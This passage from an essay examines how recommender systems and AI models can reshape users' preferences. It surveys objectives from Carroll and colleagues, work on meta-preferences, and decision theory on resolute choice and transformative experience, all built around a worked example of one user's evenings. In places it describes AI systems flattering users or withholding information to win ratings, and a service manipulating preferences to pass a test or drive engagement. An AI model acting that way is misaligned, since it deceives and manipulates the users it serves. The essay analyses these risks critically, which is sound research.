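Cooter (1998), in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, uses agreement between earlier and later preferences to explain why people might deliberately change themselves. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Cooter applies this idea to one person by treating their old and new preferences as if they belonged to two people. A "Pareto self-improvement" is a change someone makes to their own preferences that gives them access to an option both the old and the new preferences favour.

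His example is a worker who joins a religious sect and comes to value work more and leisure less. Employers expect members of the sect to work harder, so they offer him better opportunities. If the extra income makes up for the lost leisure even by his old standards, he is better off by both his old preferences and his new ones. He then has no reason to regret the change, and he does not have to decide whether loving work is better in itself than loving leisure.

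Ana's move to V fails this test because her old preferences oppose it. It would pass if becoming a keen viewer got her a job as a film critic that she would have wanted even as a reader. The mixed evening also fails, though less obviously. She prefers it to reading in every preference state, but she could have had it without changing her tastes, so the change did not give her access to it.

Cooter says in a footnote that the option favoured by both sets of preferences only has to become available to the person, who need not choose it. This makes the test weaker than it first appears, because someone could gain such an option but, with their new tastes, choose something their old self would have hated. On Friday Ana could still have a mixed evening, which ranks above reading in both her first and last ratings, but she chooses video.

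Cooter wants to show that punishment can improve people. If the law punishes dishonesty severely enough, becoming honest can be a gain even by a dishonest person's standards. But a company could use the same method to pass the test. If the service pestered Ana with notifications until she rated an evening of reading at 1, switching to V would be a gain by her old ratings as well as her new ones. To prevent this, the test has to compare the change with what would have happened without the system.

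### Eight objectives for a system that can change its user

Before training a system to maximise a user's ratings, a designer has to decide which ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including two of their own, the constrained objective and ParetoUD. In the formulas, r(θ, t) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θₜ at step t and ends in θ_H. Each sum covers all the steps. The last column applies each objective to Ana's ten evenings, assuming that the service maximises her ratings instead of her hours and that she would otherwise have read every evening.

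| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness | Best plan for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Rewards moving people into states that give high ratings | M first, then V sooner or later |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Ignores all earlier objections | M every evening |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Can hold people to outdated preferences | M every evening |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ with no system) × r(θ, t) | Gives up on helping people improve beyond the no-system baseline | M every evening |
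| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), allowing only policies that leave preferences on the no-system baseline | May allow little except inaction | R for nine evenings, then M |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable | M once, then V |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ\*, t) for one chosen state θ\* | Somebody has to choose the state | Depends on the state |
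| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must satisfy every reachable state | Often allows only inaction | M for at least eight evenings, then V or M |

Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information, since anything that wins the reader over by the end earns a reward. In Ana's case, the best plan depends on how the ratings in one row of her table compare with those in another. Ten mixed evenings score 60 by the ratings she would have afterwards, and the path to video scores 58. If every rating in her bottom row were one point higher, which would not change her preferences, the path to video would score 68 and become the better plan.

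Initial reward gives a system nothing to gain from changing ratings it will never use, but it can still harm the user. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial reward can also give a system a reason to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

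Ana's case is milder. She first rates M highest, so a service that maximises her first ratings will offer her a mixed evening at once. From the next evening she would prefer V, but the service will never offer it.

The natural shifts objective uses the preferences a person would have had at each step without the system, so it can allow for someone like Charlie changing his mind. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet. The constrained objective forbids any departure from the baseline except, oddly, at the end. The service can offer Ana a mixed evening on the tenth night because her tastes will not change until the eleventh.

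### Unambiguous desirability

The last objective in the table requires unambiguous desirability, which means that every preference state the user could reach ranks the system's policy at least as high as inaction. If EU_θ(π) is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect from policy π, the condition is:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Several policies may pass. ParetoUD chooses one that cannot be improved for any preference state without making things worse for another or failing the condition. For Ana, the totals are:

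| Ten evenings | Rated when used to R | Rated when used to M | Rated when used to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| One mixed, then nine of video | 24 | 69 | 58 |
| Mixed only | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Eight mixed, then two of video | 52 | 62 | 44 |

Ana's actual path fails the test because 24 is less than 50, however much she likes it later. Ten mixed evenings pass easily. The test avoids the comparability problem because it only compares totals in the same column. Adding points to one of Ana's preference states would raise every total in that column equally, so the comparison would not change.

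But the last plan also passes, and it leaves her used to video on the eleventh evening. A company that tested only ten evenings at a time could take her to V just before one test ended and start the next with a user who already prefers video.

The condition often rules out everything except inaction, because a policy fails if the user in even one reachable state would prefer inaction to it. The original Bob, for instance, would rather never see a conspiracy theory, so the system can never show him one. A policy can fail even because of a state it would not bring about. Suppose that Ana, once used to video, found mixed evenings frustrating and rated them at 1 instead of 4. Ten mixed evenings would then score 10 in the last column, against 30 for reading, and would fail. No other plan would pass either, so the service would have to leave her with her books, even though she would rate mixed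 evenings that low only if it offered her V.

The same test would stop the librarian from leading Carla to novels and the trainer from getting Diana off the couch, because both women object at first. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it. This advice is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but it would rule out much teaching. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would probably lead to inaction too often to be useful in practice.

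### Staying close to safe shifts

All these objectives assume that the designer knows how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to learn this from a platform's records, then penalise a recommender for causing changes that differ too much from those that seem safe.

The researchers begin with a user model, a neural network trained on what a platform showed people and what they chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed rule uses these to predict the next choice. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers train the network by comparing the predicted choices with the ones people made. They can then simulate how users would respond to a new recommender that no real user has seen.

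Next the researchers need a standard of safety. One candidate is that the user's initial preferences stay the same. The other is that they develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no system at all. Ideally, the researchers would know how people would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it, but nobody is in that position.

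To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, they take the items a user chose and ask how much these would have been worth to the user with the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximises a weighted sum, where *u*ₜ is the user's preferences at step *t*, *u*₀ the initial ones and *u*ₜʳ those under random recommendations:

value by *u*ₜ + ν₁ × value by *u*₀ + ν₂ × value by *u*ₜʳ

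The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. In the experiments all three terms counted equally. For recommenders with a long planning horizon and simulated users, the results were:

| Value of the items chosen | No penalty | Penalty, trained on the simulated users | Penalty, trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
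| By the user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained on the learned model, which is encouraging because a real company could not experiment freely on its users. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company might be reluctant to accept. The learned model also overestimated the systems most in need of checking. It predicted a total of 7.17 across the three measures for an unpenalised recommender trained on it, when the true figure was 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

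The random baseline would give Ana little protection. Suppose a service offers her R, M or V with equal probability each evening. On average, she would accept a mixed evening on the third night and a full evening of video three nights later. After that she would refuse everything else. Random recommendations also lead her to V, so under this standard the change would count as natural, and the main objection would be to its speed. The other standard, her initial preferences, would count against V, but also against any welcome change that she would have rated badly at first. Adding the two makes the errors of each less serious, but the result still depends on the weights someone chooses.

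### Meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that an unnatural shift may be what the user wants. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender got him to enjoy mushrooms, he would be grateful for the change, even though it might never have happened otherwise. They argue that nobody can tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones by studying their causes alone, so a recommender has to learn its users' meta-preferences.

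Ana's table doesn't show whether she wants her tastes to change. She could rate V at 2 on Monday and wish she enjoyed films more because her friends talk about little else, or she could give it the same rating and be glad that video bores her. The same offers would help her in the first case and work against her in the second. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits such wishes, and suggest letting people rate changes in themselves as well as what happens around them.

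However, a one-off rating might not protect people for long if the system kept adding up their ratings from each step. Over ten steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 700 points more than leaving him alone, so a single penalty of 1,000 points for turning him into a conspiracy theorist would stop the system. Over twenty steps the lead is 1,600 points, so the system would go ahead despite the penalty. Bob's objection to the change would have to work as a veto, or count again at every step, to make a lasting difference.

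Ashton and Franklin's practical suggestion is to ask the user. A recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could warn the user first, much as film classifications warn viewers about violence. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who learns that the system has classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals could tell it that this was only a passing interest.

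They admit that this would not end manipulation, because a system could try to change the meta-preferences too. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, though a chronic illness can change them, and they leave open how easily a recommender could. A chatbot seems well placed to influence them, since it can discuss a user's ideals with her directly. Alice's assistant, which soothed her worries about health until she ate badly without guilt, may have done this. By the end she no longer wished that she wanted healthier food, so a system that consulted her meta-preferences would not have detected a problem.

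A designer could use the wishes Alice stated before the assistant had any influence. That would protect her from this kind of reassurance, but it would also hold her to those wishes if she later decided, for good reasons, that she had been too strict with herself. Initial reward has the same problem with ordinary preferences. Using what she wants her meta-preferences to be would only postpone the problem.

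### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* tries to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later values. It begins with *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), which claims that human values are malleable. The series then argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, that AI systems can increasingly affect both kinds, and that these systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A service that maximised Charlie's initial ratings could fail the second requirement without changing him.

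Ammann argues that whether a change in preferences is legitimate depends on how it comes about, especially how far people direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's a mixture of the two.

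Ana's position is much like Finley's. She could have stopped on any evening, which counts in the service's favour. But the freedom to stop protects people only while they still want to stop, and by Wednesday she ranked V first. To direct the change as Daniel did, she would have had to know on Tuesday where the offer was likely to lead.

### When the answers themselves are unstable

Any test that relies on asking people also has to distinguish changed preferences from inconsistent answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of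 the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

Errors of this size would badly distort a before-and-after test. Suppose a user's opinion of her evenings never changes, but each time someone asks, she has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer. Her answers before and after will differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A company that surveyed a thousand such users would find about 180 apparent changes of mind. To detect real ones, it would need to ask each person several times, or compare them with people who had not used the service.

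Some of the instability followed a pattern, with some participants relying more and more on the one feature of the patients that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have worked out what they thought, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so the paper concludes that they need to collect people's reasons as well.

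Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape preferences and propose limits on how they do it. They call these limits "meta-preferences", though they are rules for the system and need not be wishes of the user. A system must not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, or make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. The person must mostly endorse the outcome when looking back. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. The fifth rule, bounded influence, limits how far preferences may depart from a baseline, both at any one step and in total:

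Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline.

The rule about looking back would not help Ana, who endorses her evenings on Friday, so only the other rules could protect her. Bounded influence is the most promising, because its limit on the total could catch a change that happens in small steps. But the result depends on how the designer measures distance. One option is to count the pairs of options that have swapped places in a person's ranking, which Kanwal and Tran suggest as a way to measure conflict between a person's layers of preference. Ana's ranking changes from M, R, V to V, M, R after a single mixed evening, and then stays the same. By this measure, a service that stopped at mixed evenings would have influenced her as much as one that went on to V.

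The designer also has to choose a baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing a system against no intervention is wrong for someone who is already addicted, since the system may need to change that person's course. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. Carla's librarian would be a natural choice for a reading app, but it is harder to find an equivalent for a video service.

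## Whether it is rational to decline an offer whose effects are foreseen

Ana has a choice on Tuesday, whatever rule the service follows. Suppose she knows her whole table. She knows that a mixed evening would make her want a full evening of video, that the service would offer her one on Wednesday, and that she would be content with it. She turns down the mixed evening and reads instead.

A friend might call Ana's refusal irrational. She rates the mixed evening at 6 and reading at 5, so she is refusing what she likes better. She prefers a mixed evening to reading in all three of her preference states, and if she accepted, she would have no regrets on Friday. Her only reason to refuse is that she would later want, and get, something she doesn't want now.

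The friend is right about every rating but has misdescribed the offer. If accepting leads to video every evening from Wednesday, then accepting scores only 24 points over ten evenings on her first ratings, against 50 for reading. She gains one point tonight and loses three every evening afterwards, so refusing is better even over the first two evenings (10 points against 8).

But the friend has a better reply. Ten mixed evenings would be worth 60, so why doesn't Ana accept the mixed evening and then refuse the video?

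### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asks whether people who are free to reconsider their best plan will keep to it. In his model, they give less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. Suppose a man gives full weight to today's pleasures, half to tomorrow's and two-fifths to those of the day after. Today he prefers 15 units of pleasure in two days to 10 tomorrow, because 15 × 0.4 = 6 and 10 × 0.5 = 5. Tomorrow he will compare 10 units at once with 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and take the 10. Strotz shows that such conflicts disappear only if each day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, as with 1, ½, ¼.

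People who don't see the conflict coming are naive choosers. Those who do see it can precommit, which means removing or penalising the later choice. Or they can follow what Strotz calls consistent planning and choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which makes them sophisticated choosers. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even after coming to prefer something else. For Ana, the three compare like this:

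| | What she expects on Tuesday | What happens | Total by her first ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To stay with mixed evenings | One mixed evening, then nine of video | 24 |
| Sophisticated | To want video if she accepts | Ten evenings of reading | 50 |
| Resolute | To want video and refuse it | Ten mixed evenings | 60 |

The figure of 50 assumes that Ana's life goes on after the tenth evening. If it didn't, she could safely accept a mixed evening on the last night and reach 51.

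Foresight doesn't always change what people should do. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers follow the same plan even though their tastes change. If Ana rated video at 5 instead of 7 once she was used to mixed evenings, she would accept the mixed evening and stay there, whether or not she had thought ahead.

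Strotz's man will change his mind whatever he does, because time passes, but Ana's preferences will change only if she accepts the first offer. She can therefore prevent the conflict by refusing it. She would then avoid the 24 but also give up the 60.

### Whether to keep a plan against a present preference

Strotz thinks it irrational to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was best yesterday. By Wednesday a resolute Ana would rate video at 7 and a mixed evening at 6, so on his view she should take the video. If she can predict on Tuesday that she will take it, the 60 was never available to her.

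The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves you best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains their view with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and if you can see that at midnight, you probably can't form the intention. People who carry out plans that were worth adopting can form it and get the million, so on Gauthier and McClennen's view it is rational for them to drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd.

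Ana's position on Wednesday is very similar to that of the person in the toxin puzzle. By her ratings that day, ten mixed evenings are worth 60 and ten evenings of reading only 40, so she should be glad that she didn't refuse on Tuesday. But one mixed evening followed by nine of video is worth 69. She would do best to make a sincere resolution and then break it, just as the person in the puzzle would do best to intend to drink and then not drink. Anyone who thinks it rational to drink the toxin should also think it rational for Ana to go on refusing video.

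Michael Bratman's defence of planning helps Ana less. He thinks a rational planner should consider how she will see things at the end, and usually should not abandon a plan if she would regret doing so. This applies to someone who wants to save for retirement but spends each contribution on a small treat, because she will regret it when she is old. Ana would not regret accepting both offers, because by the ratings she would then have, the path to video is worth 58 and ten mixed evenings are worth 40. If she had an aim that survived the change in her tastes, such as finishing a degree in literature, she would have the same reason as the saver to keep to her plan.

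Richard Holton's account of resolutions requires less. It can be rational not to reopen a question you have settled, because constant reconsideration takes effort and exposes you to temptation. Ana could then refuse video without weighing it up again, though this is difficult because the service raises the question again every evening.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolutions are central. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to surf the web doesn't need to fix a time to stop, as long as she stops soon enough to finish. But this flexibility depends on her being able to stop later, and each extra second online barely affects that ability. A single evening of video, by contrast, changes Ana's ratings, and she would then have to return to mixed evenings against a preference of two points instead of one.

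Even if keeping the plan is rational, Ana may not manage it. Suppose she watches video every evening after she first gives in. By her first ratings, her chance of resisting on each of the nine later evenings must then be above about 93 per cent for accepting the mixed evening to be better than reading. A person who knows that she usually gives in after a week should refuse the offer on Tuesday.

### Taking the later choice away

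Precommitment would give Ana the 60 points without relying on her willpower. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* takes its title from the best-known example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors into danger. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him if he struggled.

Elster's book opens by describing natural selection as a machine that accepts any mutation that is an improvement, by criteria that change each time it accepts one. A naive Ana chooses in much the same way. The machine cannot wait, in Elster's sense of refusing a favourable step to take a better one later. Suppose a protein of form A could change to B, which is better, or to C, which is better still, but could not change from B to C. If the mutation to B happens first, natural selection accepts it, and C can no longer be reached. Elster considers the ability to wait a crucial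 feature of human choice.

So refusing an improvement is not in itself a sign of irrationality. But Ana is refusing a mixed evening to avoid something worse, rather than to wait for something better. The outcome she is avoiding is worse only by her current ratings.

People pay for precommitment in ordinary life. Strotz mentions savings clubs that pay poor interest, and he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Ana might ask the service to block full evenings of video for the next ten days. By her ratings on Tuesday, the block would be worth up to ten points to her, the difference between 60 and 50.

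The service might even gain by offering the block. A sophisticated Ana who refuses everything watches for 5 hours over ten evenings, but with the block she would watch for 15. A naive Ana would watch for 28.5 hours, but she wouldn't ask for a block because she doesn't expect to need one. The service would lose only if offering the block made naive users think about how much they would end up watching.

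Strotz thinks people would precommit more often if they were surer of what they will want and what opportunities they will have. For example, Ana might be ill next week and want only to watch films.

Pelc's *Ulysses Unbound* raises the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. It helps that the song ends, because once the ship is out of earshot, Ulysses presumably agrees again with his original order. Ana's wish for video, however, would not fade while she kept having mixed evenings, so she might ask the service to lift the block every day until it expired.

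### Wanting fewer options

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show that a person who would pay to have fewer options can be consistent, even though nobody has to take an option just because it is there. Their example is a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian meal, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger if one is on the menu. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant because she would otherwise give in, or because resisting would spoil her lunch.

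Gul and Pesendorfer give every menu *A* a value:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), for x and y in A

Here *u* measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the *v* of the most tempting option minus the *v* of the chosen option.

Suppose Ana's first ratings supply *u*, so a mixed evening is worth 6, video 2 and reading 5. Let only video be tempting.

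| Options on Wednesday | How tempting video is | What she chooses | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed evening only | – | Mixed | 6 |
| Mixed or video | 3 | Mixed | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Mixed or video | 5 | Video | 2 + 5 − 5 = 2 |
| Video only | – | Video | 2 |
| Reading only | – | Reading | 5 |

When the temptation is 3, Ana resists it but has an unpleasant evening. She would rather have had only books to choose from. The resolute chooser's total of 60 did not include this unpleasantness. When it is included, one mixed evening and nine evenings of successful resistance are worth 6 + 9 × 3 = 33, well below the 50 for reading. For accepting and then resisting to be better than reading, resistance must lower the value of each evening by less than about 1.1 points. Ana can therefore have good reason to refuse the mixed evening even if she is certain she would never give in.

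The main condition behind the formula is an axiom called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B:

if A ≿ B, then A ≿ A ∪ B ≿ B

Someone who never feels temptation would value the combined menu as much as A, because the best option is still there. The axiom also allows the combined menu to be worse than A, as it is for Ana, who values A at 6, the combined menu at 3 and B at 2. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that people satisfy this axiom and standard conditions on how they rank menus and chances of getting them exactly when some *u* and *v* represent their preferences in this way.

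The axiom does exclude some understandable preferences. Ana might be able to resist either of two good series when only one is offered, but not when both are. The combined menu would then be worse for her than either separate one, which set betweenness forbids. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation and propose weaker conditions instead. Temptations may well add up in this way on a home page with hundreds of titles, so Ana's refusal isn't irrational just because it breaks the axiom.

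In this model preferences never change, whereas Strotz's people disagree with their later selves. The difference affects what counts as helping someone. If Ana's tastes change, blocking video serves her Tuesday preferences but frustrates her Wednesday ones. If she is only tempted, the block makes her better off by a standard she holds on both days. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, show that no finite record of choices is enough to distinguish the two explanations, so Ana can't settle the matter from her past choices. She would have to ask herself whether, on a calm Wednesday morning, she would still be glad to have no video that night.

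### The case for accepting

Suppose the answer is no, and by Wednesday morning she would want the video. There are then several arguments for accepting the mixed evening, knowing how it would affect her.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction treats even drug habits as the result of forward-looking choice. In the theory, a person knows that using something today will make them want more of it tomorrow and may harm them, and chooses whatever gives the greatest total satisfaction over time. On this approach, the rows of Ana's table could describe a single fixed set of tastes rather than rival points of view. What she enjoys would depend on what she is used to, much as a pianist enjoys difficult music more after years of practice. If so, she should add up the satisfaction she will actually get each evening. The total is 61 for accepting both offers and 50 for reading, so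 refusing is a mistake.

This conclusion faces the comparability problem, since lowering her whole bottom row by two points would reverse it. The theory also has trouble explaining why people throw away their cigarettes. Someone who maximises total satisfaction has no need to restrict their later choices, because they can trust themselves to choose well. The economist Yuengert considers this a serious failure, since addicts and people who fear addiction often limit their choices.

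Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, distinguishes a rule-oriented self, which imposes discipline, from an impulsive self, which favours spontaneity, and sees no reason to presume that it is desirable for the first to prevail. Too much discipline can make people rigid and unhappy. His extreme example is Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, walks and bedtime to the minute and had a servant wake him at five every morning, however much he pleaded to stay in bed.

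The impulsive self is not always short-sighted either. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned at once to pledge money, because they wanted to commit themselves before their caution returned. Cowen adds that marketing designed to break down people's self-control may do more good than harm if they had too much self-control to begin with.

Cowen's argument is a useful warning against assuming that the Ana who reads is the real Ana. Perhaps she reads every night because she feels guilty when she relaxes. But Cowen wants a balance between the two selves, and says the rule-oriented self may need to win when someone abuses alcohol or hard drugs. For Ana, balance would mean dividing each evening between reading and relaxing. His argument supports accepting the first offer much more strongly than accepting the second.

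A more radical argument is that Ana is biased if she gives her first preferences any special authority, since they too are a product of what she was used to. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest living brother divides the income from an estate and favours himself, then dies and leaves the next division to the next brother. An outsider would have no reason to take the eldest brother's side. If Ana's later self will live through nine of the ten evenings, it seems unfair for her Tuesday self to decide how she spends them.

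However, the brothers all exist whatever the eldest decides, whereas the Ana who loves video will exist only if Ana accepts the mixed evening. If she refuses, no one ends up reading unhappily, because the Ana who reads on Friday will be used to reading and will like it. The Ana who loves video would have a strong claim to consideration once she existed, but it is much less clear that she has a claim to be brought into existence. Von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom avoids this question by assuming that people would choose the path of improvements.

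### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own theory treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members have different values, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of their utilities. The weights depend partly on how closely each self is connected to the present one through shared memories, beliefs and values. Past selves can also count, because the present self benefits from the sacrifices they made.

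In a simplified version, let *w* be the weight on Ana's first ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the ratings she would have after accepting both offers. Reading is better than the path to video if:

50w + 30(1 − w) > 24w + 58(1 − w)

This simplifies to 54*w* > 28, so Ana should refuse if *w* is above about 0.52. If she gives a weight of 0.5 to her present self and 0.1 to her self of last year, who had the same ratings, *w* is 0.6 and she should refuse. If she gives half the total weight to her future self, she should accept.

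The simplification favours accepting, because ten evenings of reading are valued partly by the tastes of someone who has stopped reading, which Ana will never have if she refuses. If each path is judged instead by the ratings she would have at the end of it, reading is worth 50 whatever the weights, and refusing is better once *w* exceeds about 0.24. But this version is more sensitive to the comparability problem. Adding a point to every rating in her bottom row would raise its threshold to about 0.41, while the first version's threshold would stay at 0.52.

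Neither version specifies which weights Ana should use. Pettigrew thinks rationality sets few strict limits on them, so two people with the same ratings and the same foresight could reasonably make different choices. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, partly because acting on such values is alienating. A student who despises money may expect to care about it later and still not want to study business. Coming to prefer films to books is a smaller change for most people, though perhaps not for a novelist.

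### When refusing is a mistake

Ana should accept the mixed evening if she can block full evenings of video, or can refuse them reliably and without much effort. Ten mixed evenings are worth at least ten points more than reading on all three sets of her ratings, so no way of weighing her selves would justify staying with her books. Her friend's charge is correct in that case, and also if her ratings share a scale and she should simply maximise the total satisfaction she will feel.

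If she can't stop at mixed evenings, she has to choose between reading and the path that leads to video. If she ought to act on what she values now, and those values concern only the evenings themselves, as her first ratings do, then refusing is the only rational choice. Many people also care about being content later, whatever contents them. Rationality alone doesn't seem to settle how much they should care about that, so they can rationally refuse or accept.

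## Whether it is rational to decline when the effects cannot be foreseen

Few people could fill in a table like Ana's. On Tuesday she might know only the top row, her present ratings, and not what a mixed evening would lead her to want next. She can still reason about the risk. By those ratings, ten evenings are worth 60 if she stops at mixed ones, 50 if she only reads and 24 if she goes on to video. If accepting has a probability *q* of taking her all the way to video, it is worth 60 − 36*q*. That is less than 50 once *q* is above about 0.28, so she can sensibly refuse even if she thinks she would probably stop at mixed evenings.

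This works because she can assign a value to every outcome. She has watched films before and knows roughly what an evening of them is like. Someone who has never been close to a chatbot may be unable to assign a value to the companionship it offers.

### Outcomes that are hard to value in advance

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that ordinary expected-value reasoning fails for some choices. In such reasoning, a person gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Paul's main example is having a first child. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has learned all the science of colour in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves, she can't know what seeing red is like, so in Paul's view she can't know how much she would like it either.

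Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person has to have it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes what the person most cares about. Parenthood is usually both. People who decide by imagining life as a parent therefore cannot assign a value to it, and a lucky guess would not make their choice rational. Cautious rules, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also fail because they need a value for each outcome. On Paul's account, nobody can rationally choose to stay childless on this basis either, so ignorance alone does not favour saying no.

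Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Most of us have never spent a year in solitary confinement, but we know we would hate it. We can rely on what others say and do, and on similar experiences of our own. In their example, a funfair has a free "Mystery Closet" that gives people an experience they have never had before. All of its thousands of customers were glad they went in, so Mary should go in too. They add that Paul's argument would paralyse almost every decision, since even a first date might one day lead to parenthood.

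Their reply is convincing for the closet, but testimony is less useful when the experience changes the witnesses. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who accepted are delighted with their new lives, but the bite may have changed what they want. Ana would have the same problem if she asked people who watch video every evening. If they were like her, they would sincerely rate video at 6 and reading at 3. She would learn more by asking how many hours they watch and when they last finished a book, because she could judge those facts by her own standards.

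### Drifting into a large change

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for a decision that a person knows will transform their beliefs and desires and can't be undone. People who drift also make decisions, but they don't realise that any of them is a big one. They can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps shaped the rest of their lives. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever making a definite decision about it.

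If Ana knows only her top row, she is drifting. She decides something every evening, but she never decides whether to become a person who watches video all evening. Paul's problem doesn't arise for her, because she doesn't know she has a large choice to make.

*Youtube self-radicalization as a bespoke transformative experience*, by Alfano, applies the idea of transformative experience to recommender systems. Such experiences can be slow and undramatic, as when someone who once despised football moves to a new town and gradually starts to support its team. Alfano worries that a feed optimised for engagement could slowly turn a viewer from a disbeliever into a zealot through a sequence tailored to that person. His later audit with colleagues did not establish how many people follow such routes.

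Tailoring also weakens the case for relying on testimony. The closet's customers all had much the same experience, but if a feed gives each user a different one, nobody else has had Ana's. The nearest thing to testimony is the company's records of similar users, which she can't see.

Ullmann-Margalit also gives a reason to accept small steps, since she thinks it reasonable to break a big decision into smaller, reversible ones where possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. These people know what they are trying out, even if it may look like drifting. A mixed evening seems an ideal trial because Ana could go back to her books the next day, but it would also change the ratings by which she judged the trial. She would do better to decide beforehand what would count as a bad result, such as a week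 without reading, and ask a friend to remind her.

### Whether an AI adviser could help

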